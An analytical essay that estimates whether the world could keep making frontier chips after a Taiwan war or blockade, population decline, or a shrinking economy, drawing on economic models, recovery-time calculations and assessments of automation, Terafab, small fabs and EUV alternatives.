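In 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated how much output the world would lose in the first year of a US-China war over Taiwan, and in the first year of a Chinese blockade.

| Change in output, first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |

The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its output and Japan 14.7 percent. Frontier chips depend on South Korea for memory and on Japan for photoresist.

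Bloomberg Economics assumed that losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62 percent and of less advanced ones by 31 percent, and that output in industries that use chips would fall about in proportion. In its war scenario, China also stops exporting its own older chips and fighting disrupts shipping, so production outside China falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and by 65 percent in other industries that depend on chips. The economists also added the effects of tariffs and a financial shock.

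The proportional rule could overstate or understate the losses. Stockpiled chips would reduce them, but one missing chip can keep a whole car from leaving the factory. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the war would reduce world output by more than 15 percent. The 40 percent figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars.

Other estimates of the cost of a war are similar. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) cites earlier figures from the same economists of $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, also gives $10 trillion for a war. The institute estimates that a blockade would reduce world output by 2.8 percent, about half of Bloomberg's figure. But it expects Taiwan to lose nearly 40 percent of its output, more than three times as much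 as Bloomberg does. Estimates for a blockade evidently depend heavily on the economists' assumptions.

If the world economy shrank by 10 percent, it would still be more than twice the central estimate of the minimum size needed for frontier chips, which is at most $36 trillion. Only the most demanding estimate, $104 trillion, is about as large as that smaller economy. War endangers production mainly by destroying fabs, scattering their staff and cutting them off from their suppliers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several ways this could happen, including attacks on the few sites that make lithography machines and their optics. Even a quick, bloodless invasion could stop production if other countries then halted trade. The paper quotes Mark Liu, TSMC's chair at the time, as saying that nobody could control the company by force and that an invasion would leave its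 fabs inoperable.

A blockade might leave Taiwan's fabs undamaged, but power would soon become scarce because the island imports nearly all its gas and has kept only about 11 days' supply in reserve. Bloomberg Economics expects customers' stocks of chips to run out within weeks, and thinks idle fabs could need months to resume exports after the blockade ended. Even a short power cut can disrupt production for weeks. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and needed more than a month to return to normal, even though its staff and suppliers were close by.

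### Twenty months or fifteen years?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC and another that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The post links the first estimate to a report but doesn't name the report or give its assumptions.

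Intel or Samsung might need twenty months to match TSMC's technology. Both already make chips on processes they consider equivalent to TSMC's 2-nanometre process. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies with billions of dollars to spend have not yet caught up, and Samsung has been trying to match TSMC's yields since about 2018. Losing Taiwan would remove the leading chipmaker but would not improve its rivals' technology.

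An estimate of 20 months to replace Taiwan's output is too short. A new fab takes around 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to figures dnhkng cites, and engineers then need more time to raise its yield. Rivals could use their spare capacity sooner, but they have little of it during a boom. Customers would also have to redesign their chips for another company's process.

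The 15-year figure comes from the introduction to ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 podcast transcript. The introduction gives no model or source for it. A guest, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said only that other countries would be "a decade behind, at least" if they lost access to Taiwan's engineers as well as its fabs.

The claim that output would fall to the level of the early 2000s is hard to reconcile with how much capacity lies elsewhere. Chipmakers bought 4 to 5 billion square inches of silicon wafers a year then and more than 12 billion in 2024, so production would have to fall by about two thirds. Bloomberg's figures imply that the world would keep 38 percent of its most advanced logic capacity and 69 percent of the rest. Output could fall that far only if fabs in other countries also stopped, for example because they could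 not get Taiwanese materials or because the war had closed Asian sea lanes. Either could happen for a time, but a shortage of materials is unlikely to last 15 years.

A rough estimate of the recovery time starts from that remaining 38 percent. If capacity outside Taiwan then grows at a yearly rate of *g*, the time needed to replace what was lost is

years = ln(1 / 0.38) / ln(1 + *g*).

It would take about ten years at 10 percent growth, five at 20 percent and just under four at 30 percent. Growth would probably be slow for the first two or three years, until new fabs opened.

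An estimate based on the supply of machines gives a similar answer. Taiwan's advanced logic capacity is equivalent to about 14 fabs of 50,000 wafers a month. If each fab needs 20 EUV machines, replacing them all would take 280 machines, almost six years of ASML's output at the 2025 rate. The true figure may be lower, because ASML could increase its output and many of Taiwan's fabs run older processes that do not use EUV. But the estimate also assumes that ASML sells every machine for the rebuilding and still gets all its parts.

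The ChinaTalk introduction also claims that replacing Taiwan's industry would take trillions of dollars. At $28 billion each, 14 fabs would cost about $390 billion. Packaging plants and older fabs would add to that. But companies were already expected to invest about $256 billion a year in fabs worldwide, so money would probably not be the main limit.

AI processors could recover sooner than chips in general if governments and customers gave them priority. At 14 processors per wafer, NVIDIA's 5.9 million processors for 2026 need about 35,000 wafers a month, about the capacity of one average advanced-logic fab. TSMC's Arizona fabs, Samsung and Intel together have more capacity than that, though they would have to drop most of their other customers. Advanced packaging would be harder to restore, because TSMC does most of it and much of the remaining capacity is also in Taiwan. Fighting could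 also cut off memory from South Korea.

How fast a new fab reaches good yields depends mostly on who runs it. TSMC's first American fab, WaferTech in Washington State, needed four years to reach normal operation in the late 1990s, according to SemiAnalysis. Even then, its profit margins were 20 to 25 percent lower than those of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs on identical products. WaferTech had the full support of TSMC's engineers in Taiwan, which a rebuilding industry might not have.

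Hassan Khan, the other guest on ChinaTalk, expected some engineers to leave Taiwan and take their expertise to fabs abroad. Such moves have become easier since 2022. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona and is speeding up plans to expand production there and in Japan, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025). Its research is still in Taiwan. If most of the research staff escaped, the industry might replace Taiwan's output in about four to eight years and keep developing new nodes in the meantime. Otherwise, Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade would be a better guess for the most advanced processes.

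## Would a shrinking population halt progress in chips?

Low birth rates would shrink the chip industry's workforce over decades, whereas a war could scatter much of it within months. This slow decline would matter less to a fab that makes the same chips every year than to an industry trying to improve them. The fab needs roughly the same staff every year, but to improve chips at a steady rate, companies have had to employ more researchers each year, because each improvement has taken more work than the last.

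### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research it took to keep up Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treat this as steady growth of 35 percent a year. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired if all of it had gone on salaries.

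The number of researchers working to improve chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or nearly 7 percent a year, while chips kept improving at a roughly constant rate. The increase ranges from eightfold to 26-fold depending on what counts as chip research. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel was tiny in 1971.

The blog Nintil suggested that Intel, the biggest spender, may have distorted the result simply by becoming less efficient. But when it recalculated the figures using only TSMC and the equipment makers, their research effort still rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015.

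Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling ideas "harder" to find. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first did. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieves far more than before. But the objection does not change how many researchers the industry needs to double density every two years.

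World population nearly doubled between 1971 and 2014, from about 3.8 billion to 7.3 billion. Most of the 18-fold increase in chip research therefore came from devoting a larger share of the world's people and money to it. That share can keep rising for a while even if the population falls, but it can't rise forever.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 18-fold estimate, later asked what would happen to progress in general if the population shrank. In the model of Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, everyone both works and has ideas, and knowledge grows at the rate

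growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the stock of knowledge, which starts at *A*₀.
- *N* is the population, which starts at *N*₀.
- *α* is a constant that sets how productive people are at finding ideas.
- *λ* measures how much extra people help. At 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
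- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. At 0, they never do.
- *η* is the rate at which the population falls, so after *t* years *N* = *N*₀ × e^(−*ηt*).
- *g* is the growth rate of knowledge at the start.

The long-run level of knowledge follows in five steps.

1. Put the falling population into the first equation. The growth rate of *A* is its change per year, d*A*/d*t*, divided by *A*, so

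   (d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *α* × *N*₀^*λ* × e^(−*ληt*) × *A*^(−*β*)

2. Multiply both sides by *A*^*β* to bring every *A* to the left:

   *A*^(*β*−1) × d*A*/d*t* = *α* × *N*₀^*λ* × e^(−*ληt*)

3. Integrate both sides from the start to year *t*:

   (*A*^*β* − *A*₀^*β*) / *β* = *α* × *N*₀^*λ* × (1 − e^(−*ληt*)) / (*λη*)

4. At the start, *g* = *α* × *N*₀^*λ* × *A*₀^(−*β*), so *α* × *N*₀^*λ* equals *g* × *A*₀^*β*. Substitute this and divide by *A*₀^*β*:

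   (*A*/*A*₀)^*β* = 1 + (*βg*/(*λη*)) × (1 − e^(−*ληt*))

5. Over time e^(−*ληt*) shrinks towards zero, and *A* levels off at

   *A*₀ × (1 + *βg*/(*λη*))^(1/*β*)

Suppose knowledge starts out growing by 1 percent a year, the population falls by 1 percent a year, *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3, which is close to the estimate for the US economy. The bracket is then 1 + 3 × 0.01/0.01, or 4, and its cube root is 1.59. Knowledge ends up 59 percent above today's level and never rises further. Half of that rise comes in the first 49 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures match a population that falls by 0.5 percent a year.)

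Progress would slow sharply even with a constant population. In this example, growth drops from 1 percent to 0.4 percent after 50 years if the population stays constant, and to 0.28 percent if it shrinks. The difference becomes decisive only over centuries, because knowledge keeps growing without limit with a constant population but approaches a ceiling with a shrinking one.

Jones says the results are not a forecast. The model also assumes that people never lose knowledge. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall instead of levelling off. Leaving out this decay is a serious flaw when applying the model to chipmaking, where much of the know-how exists only in experienced teams.

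### Chips in the model

For chips, *β* is much lower, at 0.2 compared with 3.4 for the whole US economy. Research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while density rose by 35 percent, and 7/35 is 0.2. To keep up the pace after each doubling of density, the chip industry needed only about 15 percent more researchers (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), while the whole economy would need about ten times as many after a doubling of productivity. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research effort in chips rose so much because demand for better chips made the research worth paying for.

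Suppose chip research starts from growth of 35 percent a year and its workforce then shrinks by 1 percent a year. With *λ* at 1, growth falls to about 9 percent a year after 30 years, compared with about 11 percent if the workforce stays constant. So nearly all of the slowdown comes from the workforce no longer growing, and the shrinkage adds little for several decades.

The long-run result is less believable. The bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 0.35/0.01, or 8, and raising it to the power of 1/0.2 gives a final density 32,768 times the starting level. Multiplying the density of TSMC's 3 nanometre process by 32,768 gives about seven transistors per square nanometre, roughly one for each silicon atom on the wafer's surface. *β* would surely rise long before density reached that level, even if companies stacked transistors in layers.

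It has probably risen already. Density increased from 138 million transistors per square millimetre on TSMC's 5 nanometre process to 224 million on its 3 nanometre process, a gain of at most about 20 percent a year, while TSMC's research budget nearly tripled between 2018 and 2025. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on *β* if the research workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year. Only the first row uses the historical estimates.

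| *β* | Growth at the start | Final density compared with the start | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% a year | 32,768 times | 15 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 121 times | 7 |
| 1 | 20% | 21 times | 4 |
| 3 | 20% | 4 times | 2 |

The model fits a single industry badly in two other ways. First, it is too pessimistic because *N* includes everyone in Jones's economy. A chip company can hire people away from other work, so the number of chip researchers can grow while the population falls.

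The other assumption makes the model too optimistic. With *λ* at 1, half as many people find ideas half as fast, however few are left. But half of the team that polishes mirrors for EUV machines might produce no usable mirrors. Jones points out that in an earlier model by the economist Paul Romer, a population below a certain size does no research because the market is too small to reward it. Romer's assumption is closer to the truth for chips.

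### Smaller markets

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy. He concludes that if the economy falls to half its peak, innovation will fall to half its peak rate or less.

Hanson also expects a shrinking economy to lose economies of scale. Growing economies adopt methods with high fixed costs and low costs per unit, and shrinking ones would return to methods with lower fixed costs and higher costs per unit. Suppose an advanced process costs $10 billion to set up and $100 per chip, while an older one costs $2 billion and $200 per chip. The advanced process is cheaper for 100 million chips, at $20 billion against $22 billion, but the older one is cheaper for 60 million, at $14 billion against $16 billion. If demand fell that far, the industry would go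 back to the older process even though it still knew how to run the advanced one.

One of Hanson's readers objected that slower innovation is not the same as none. Hanson replied that in an economy shrinking at a steady rate, each year adds a smaller fraction to everything produced so far, so the total approaches a limit. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, also on Overcoming Bias, he estimates that limit. An economy that halves every *H* years produces as much over its whole future as one of the same size that doubles every *D* years produces in

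*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years.

If the economy doubles every 24 years while growing and halves every 60 years while shrinking, the decline would produce about 43 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Hanson assumes 30 more years of growth before the decline begins, which brings the total to about 73 years' worth. Other birth rates give totals between 58 and 92.

Chip history does not support a fixed link between innovation and the size of the economy. Research effort on chips grew several times faster than the world economy. Makers of chipmaking machines developed EUV lithography while their sales were below the 2000 peak. However, they could expect sales to recover, which companies in Hanson's shrinking economy could not.

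The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears reach a milder conclusion, that a smaller world would make slower progress in some areas and none in others. They stress fixed costs, because many products are worth developing only if enough people want them. Their main evidence comes from medicine, where a study by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that a 1 percent larger market brought 4 percent more new drugs. They argue that borders matter little, since a researcher in Japan benefits from customers in Brazil.

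The drug result does not carry over directly to chips, because a drug serves patients with one disease, while nearly every buyer of advanced chips helps pay for the same node. The first effect of a smaller market would therefore be longer gaps between nodes, as customers would take longer to cover the cost of each one.

The size of the market also depends on income, so a smaller population can still buy more chips if each person gets richer. Even if total output fell by 1 percent a year, a world economy of $125 trillion would take about 125 years to shrink to $36 trillion, the central estimate of the smallest economy that could support frontier chip fabrication while spending the same share of its output on TSMC as today.

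### The world and the chip countries

The United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at about 80 percent, up from about 30 percent, according to the head of its population division, quoted in AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) still used the same projections in July 2026 and dates the peak to 2084.

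The world's population could peak earlier. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports that people are probably already having too few children to keep it constant in the long run. Even so, a peak in 2084 would extend Hanson's limit to about a hundred years' worth of innovation.

The countries that make chips are shrinking much sooner. According to Geruso and Spears, Japan's population has been falling for over a decade and China's since 2022. Taiwan's and South Korea's peaked around 2020. The table uses UN figures for the world and China, and each government's medium forecast for the others.

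| | Population | Forecast | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8.2 billion (2024) | 10.2 billion (2100) | +0.3% |
| China | 1.4 billion (2024) | 633 million (2100) | −1.0% |
| Japan | 126 million (2020) | 87 million (2070) | −0.7% |
| South Korea | 52 million (2022) | 36 million (2072) | −0.7% |
| Taiwan | 23 million (2024) | 15 million (2070) | −1.0% |

The number of workers falls faster than the total population because the people who remain are older. South Korea forecasts that its population aged 15 to 64 will drop from 37 million to under 17 million over the same 50 years.

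Taiwan could probably staff its existing fabs for decades despite falling births, but it would struggle to keep expanding its research teams from its own graduates. About 248,000 children were born there in 2002 and are now finishing university, compared with about 135,000 born in 2024. TSMC hired more than 9,200 people in 2025, equal to 3.7 percent of the 2002 group but 6.8 percent of the 2024 group, who will turn 22 in 2046. Replacing the 2,500 or so who left would take less than 2 percent of the 2024 group. The comparison is rough, because TSMC also hires abroad and takes on experienced people.

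Other countries will still have plenty of young people. The UN expects the populations of India, Indonesia, Nigeria and the United States to keep growing beyond 2054, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s* (2024). Chip companies would have to bring some of those people to Taiwan and South Korea or move more research abroad. Either change would be slow, and it would be easier to start before today's experienced teams retire.

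### Making up for fewer people

A better-educated population might produce more ideas even as it shrinks. *Depopulation Fears Are Overblown* (2026) describes a 2024 model from the University of Göttingen in which innovation depends on people's knowledge and skills rather than their number. In the model, income per person grows by nearly 2 percent a year while the population falls by 0.5 percent a year, because parents with fewer children invest more in each child's education and each generation has more to learn. But more knowledge also takes longer to master. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors now file their first patent at an older age and that research teams have grown.

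The same article cites a study of 19 countries with falling populations. In most of them, income per person grew faster than the world average. But 16 of the 19 were former members of the Soviet bloc, which had a lot of catching up to do and could adopt technology from elsewhere. Their growth is weak evidence of what would happen if the populations of the countries that develop the technology were shrinking too.

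Many talented people have also never had the chance to do research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* points to the historical poverty of China and India and the barriers women inventors have faced. Removing such obstacles could enlarge the research workforce for decades, but only up to a point. Geruso and Spears observe that a world of one billion people with half working on innovation would have fewer innovators than a world of ten billion with a tenth doing so.

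A single industry is still far from the point where population would limit its research. To keep research effort growing by 7 percent a year, companies would have to employ about eight times as many researchers in 30 years. At today's salaries, the leading companies' research spending would rise from $30 billion a year to about $245 billion, or 0.2 percent of current world output. After 60 years it would be $2 trillion, or 1.6 percent. Rich customers could pay for the first 30 years of growth fairly easily, but the next 30 would take a large share of the world's scientists and engineers.

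Some of the decline in research productivity may also be reversible. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that the decline results from the nature of ideas. One of Hanson's readers thought that better institutions could produce more innovation than today's do, even with a tenth of the population.

AI could remove the link between population and research altogether. Jones and Hanson both name AI as a way to avoid a halt in progress, though Hanson thought it would be hard to build human-level AI before the population began to decline. AI has advanced very quickly since then, and the decline in world population is still decades away.

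If 100,000 people work on chip research and their number falls by 1 percent a year, AI systems only have to do the work of about 1,000 more researchers each year to keep total research effort constant. To raise it by 7 percent a year, as the industry did for four decades, AI systems would have to do the work of 8,000 researchers in the first year. But more researchers, human or AI, cannot shorten every step, since each trial of a new process on real wafers takes months.

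## Can automation or simpler equipment lower the minimum?

AI could also replace people inside the fabs, though machines already do most of the routine work there. Robots on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from one machine to the next, and software decides where each box goes. An engineer who builds AI models for a US chip fab says the fabs that make AI chips are fully automated except for equipment maintenance and repair. The people who remain mostly install and repair machines, look for the causes of defects and develop the next process.

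More automation would save little of a fab's cost, because even a fab with no staff would have to pay for its machines. At TSMC's average pay of about $140,000, the 3,600 to 13,000 people who might run the model 2 nanometre fab would cost $0.5 billion to $1.8 billion a year, or 5 to 18 percent of the $10.1 billion a year it costs to own and operate the fab.

AI could save more in research. If half of the chain's $30 billion research budget pays salaries, and AI does half of the work those salaries pay for at little cost, it would save $7.5 billion a year, or 15 percent of the central estimate of $50 billion for the whole chain.

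AI could further reduce the number of people needed. About half of TSMC's employees are professionals. If professionals make up the same share of workers along the whole chain and AI does half of their work, the chain would need 375,000 workers instead of 500,000, and the middle estimate of the population needed would fall from 100 million to 75 million.

### What AI has done so far

There is little public evidence that AI has made whole fabs more productive. The consulting firm McKinsey published figures on AI in fab operations in August 2026, but *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) classifies them as estimates and reports from individual uses, "not causal whole-fab throughput evidence". A fab that finds one kind of defect faster does not necessarily produce more chips, because another step may be limiting its output.

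Research prototypes have a similar weakness. *SemiFA* (2026) describes a system of four AI agents that examines images of a faulty wafer. One agent describes the defect, and the others look for its cause, rate its severity and suggest changes to the machine settings. When the system also used other information, especially data from the equipment, its reports scored 0.86 points higher on a five-point scale than when it used images alone. But GPT-4o, another AI model, did the scoring, and the test did not measure whether the advice improved yield.

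Chip design has better figures, though they come from companies that sell or use the tools. Google reported in 2024 that its AlphaChip system had shortened the wiring in parts of its sixth-generation AI processor by an average of 6.2 percent compared with its engineers' layouts. Outside researchers have disputed earlier results from the system. NVIDIA said in 2023 that 500 of its computers could do mask calculations that had required 40,000 ordinary ones, but most of that gain came from faster hardware rather than AI.

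Software that predicts equipment failures could prevent some stoppages, but companies have published little about equipment maintenance. TSMC's workforce grew by about 8 percent in 2025, so any labour that AI saved was less than the company's expansion required.

Better AI tools for chipmaking may themselves need a large industry. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) proposes training models on text, chip layouts and simulations together, but predicts that this will take more data and computing than any single laboratory or fab will provide. It therefore recommends a consortium whose members contribute data, and predicts that organising this will be harder than building it. An isolated bloc with two or three fabs would have much less data to pool.

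### Would much better AI build fabs faster?

The engineer also estimated how fast capacity would grow if AI could do all computer-based office work at ten times human speed. The estimate starts from a forecast by the industry association SEMI that capacity at 7 nanometres and below will grow by 14 percent a year. With such AI and capable humanoid robots, annual growth would rise to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two or three years. At the higher rate, capacity after three years would be 65 percent above today's level instead of 48 percent.

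The argument is that chipmaking spends much of its time waiting for physical processes:

- **Yield.** A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab is running a thousand wafers a day. AI can analyse each batch faster, but it still has to wait months for the wafers. Leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years to reach good yields.
- **Machines.** An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, and seven to nine including installation in the fab. ASML's suppliers would also need time to expand.
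- **Buildings.** Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults appear.

The engineer thinks robots would add little because purpose-built machinery already handles the wafers. A repair robot that confused two similar seals could ruin a lot of production, so fabs would test it for months before trusting it. Technicians are also quick to train, so a shortage of them is fairly easy to fix.

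The engineer calls the size of the increase a guess. The estimate would seem too low if ASML raised its output to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years, or if a simulation could predict yields without real wafers.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, makes the opposing case, though not as a direct reply. It argues that AI could speed up AI development by improving software, chip technology and chip production. Progress that depends on chip technology and production would start gradually but could become very fast. The two views are compatible for the first few years, because the engineer's estimate covers only the period before AI would have had time to redesign the machines and build factories to make them. One of the paper's authors has also agreed that improvements that need new fabs would take longer.

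Better chip designs avoid part of the delay, since an existing fab can make them without new buildings. AI may also help suppliers more than it helps fabs. Another engineer, with experience in general manufacturing, argues that most factories collect too little data to know whether a change helped, whereas TSMC already records gigabytes from each machine. Current coding agents could fix many ordinary problems, such as faulty software that stops a machining line. The engineer guesses that the cost of manufactured goods could fall by 50 to 90 percent in a heavily automated economy.

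Slow construction matters less for the minimum size of the industry than for its growth. A small industry that only replaces its fabs can wait nine months for a machine. It needs cheaper machines and fewer specialists, and AI could help with both even if it never shortened the time a wafer spends in the fab.

### Terafab

Bringing several stages of chip production under one owner might also lower the minimum. The largest such plan is Terafab, a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk. It would make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site in Grimes County, Texas. The companies expect this to shorten the production cycle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*.

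The completed site would cover 100 million square feet. The world's largest building today, in Chengdu, has about 18.9 million, according to Fortune (2026). The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to the Office of the Texas Governor (*Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). If all of that money went into 2 nanometre logic at the model fab's cost, it would buy capacity for about 30,000 wafers a month. A SpaceX filing put the cost at $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion if the company builds the later ones, according to LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*.

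Even the larger sum is far too small for the project's stated goal, which is to produce enough processors each year to use one terawatt of power. At 2 kilowatts each, that means 500 million processors, about 85 times NVIDIA's output in 2026. At 14 processors per wafer, they would require 36 million wafers a year, which would take about 60 fabs the size of the model fab. Those fabs would cost $1.7 trillion, not counting memory or packaging. The companies have not said when they expect to reach the goal.

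Musk is aiming for volume production at Terafab in the third quarter of 2028, but has put "big error bars" on the date (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). Terafab's first ASML machine was due at its Austin research site by the end of 2026, but will now arrive in early 2027 because the test line is not ready (Prior, *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker*, 2026). Tesla has discussed having Intel make its AI chips if Terafab falls further behind.

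Terafab also depends on other companies for most of the difficult parts of a frontier fab. 史's *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (2026) reports that Terafab is paying Intel to license 14A, a process that Intel does not expect to use in volume until 2028. Terafab is also looking for a memory partner and has hired staff from TSMC and Intel. The team told ASML that it might buy 100 machines between 2027 and 2030, but ASML has left most of them out of its production plans because people at the company consider the project too ambitious. Terafab has reportedly begun ordering other equipment from Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026).

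The project therefore moves fixed costs more than it removes them. Intel still has to develop the process, and the machine makers still have to pay for their research. The licence fee helps Intel cover its costs, just as an extra customer would. Merging saves some administration, but administration costs the model fab only $0.5 billion a year. Merging also saves the few days that dies usually spend travelling by air to a packaging plant, compared with about three months in the fab.

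A single owner solves the problem of dividing the money. In the earlier example with three links, the chain failed although customers paid enough, because one supplier received too small a share. A company that owned all three links would transfer the missing money, so an economy half as large could support the chain. This lowers the minimum, but only for chains that would otherwise fail because their members could not agree on prices.

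Merging can also raise the minimum. If one chipmaker owns a supplier, other chipmakers may stop buying from it because they would rather not depend on a rival. Terafab plans to make chips only for Musk's companies, so if those companies needed fewer chips than expected, it would have no outside customers to fill its fabs.

Samsung makes logic chips and high-bandwidth memory and does its own packaging, yet it has trailed TSMC in logic and SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory. Rapidus plans to combine wafer processing and packaging on one site, but it buys its process and machines from abroad.

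### Very small fabs

Minimal Fab, developed at the Japanese national research institute AIST, is an attempt to shrink the whole fab. It uses wafers half an inch across and machines about 30 centimetres wide. Each machine keeps its own interior clean, so the building needs no clean room. The aim was to cut investment to a thousandth of what a large fab needs (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*, 2016). By 2020, prices for a line started at $5.8 million (SemiMedia, *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production*, 2020).

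The system needs very few people. Its equipment runs automatically and requires no special skills. In 2019, a circuit engineer from the Japanese space agency (JAXA) ran the machines and made a working chip with about 1,000 transistors, according to JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019).

Minimal Fab, which makes chips on half-inch wafers, is very far from the frontier. An undated article in Nanoindustry says that its lithography suits features larger than 500 nanometres and that the system can process about 10,000 wafers a week. Because a 12-inch wafer has 576 times the area of a half-inch one, this equals about 75 12-inch wafers a month. One Rubin die, at around 800 square millimetres, is more than six times as large as a half-inch wafer. Minimal Fab's designers wanted to make small batches of many different chips. Shen's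 *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* reports that the Japanese government later revived the system mainly to train staff.

Filler and Reinhardt's more radical proposal, a "fab in a box", would print circuits from transistors made beforehand in a factory and suspended in a liquid ink. A printer would place the transistors on a surface, a camera would find where each had landed, and the printer would draw wires between them. The first target is a circuit of about 10,000 parts with the performance of the 180 nanometre node, wired in under ten minutes. At ten minutes per 10,000 parts, wiring a processor with Rubin's 336 billion transistors would take more than 600 years. The first transistors would come from an ordinary chip factory, so the printer would not replace the existing industry at the start.

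The start-up Fab2, formerly Atomic Semi, wants to build a factory that mass-produces small fabs, according to TechNews' *不做晶片、改「量產晶圓廠」，Jim Keller 的 Fab2 要顛覆台積電式製造模式* (2026). Its founders are the chip designer Jim Keller and Sam Zeloof, who became known for making chips at home. Mass production could make each fab much cheaper, but the factory would need many buyers, because the economies of scale would come from making fabs rather than chips.

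All these systems make it easier for a small economy to make some of its own chips. A country with a few million dollars could make simple sensors and controllers if it could import the equipment and materials.

### Alternatives to EUV

A cheaper way to print fine patterns would remove the clearest limit on the number of frontier producers. But as of October 2026, EUV was still the only technology for mass-producing chips of the few-nanometre generation, according to *EUVリソグラフィとは？* (2026), an article in AIST's magazine.

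The nearest candidate for simpler equipment is nanoimprint lithography, which presses a patterned stamp into the resist and needs neither EUV light nor its mirrors. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in 2023 and said it could print patterns fine enough for 5 nanometre chips. But the stamp touches the wafer, so it wears out, and a speck of dirt on it can cause the same defect on many chips. The stamp also has to line up with the layers below to within a few nanometres.

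Electron beams can draw even finer patterns without a mask, and mask makers already use them. They are too slow for ordinary production because they write a pattern piece by piece. The Dutch company Mapper tried to speed this up with thousands of beams but went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents.

Other groups want to use still shorter wavelengths. One is studying light of 3.1 nanometres, according to LaPedus, and others are working on X-rays. In 2025 the American start-up Substrate announced an X-ray machine that gets its light from a particle accelerator. All of these would also need new resists, masks and inspection tools. These methods might eventually be cheaper than EUV, but developing them would first add to the industry's research costs.

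### Falling back to 7 or 28 nanometres

An economy that could not support frontier chip fabrication could return to an older process it already knows. It could make 7 nanometre chips without EUV, for example, as TSMC did at first and China's fabs have done. The same AI computing would then take more chips and more electricity.

TSMC's own comparisons between processes allow a rough calculation. The company said that its 5 nanometre process packed 1.8 times as many transistors into an area of logic as its 7 nanometre process, and used 30 percent less power at the same speed. For 3 nanometres compared with 5, it gave up to 1.7 times as many transistors and up to 30 percent less power. Going back from 3 to 7 nanometres therefore requires

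1.8 × 1.7 ≈ 3.1 times as many chips of the same size, and

1 / (0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 2.0 times as much electricity.

TSMC's figures imply another 6.4-fold gain in density (2 × 2 × 1.6) and an 88 percent reduction in power between 28 and 7 nanometres. The same computing work therefore takes about 20 times as many chips and 17 times as much electricity at 28 nanometres as at 3 nanometres.

The table applies these ratios to NVIDIA's 5.9 million processors for 2026. For simplicity it treats them all as Rubin processors that use 2 kilowatts each.

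| | 3 nm | 7 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 5.9 million | 18 million | 116 million |
| Wafers per month | 35,000 | 107,000 | 690,000 |
| Power | 12 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts | 206 gigawatts |

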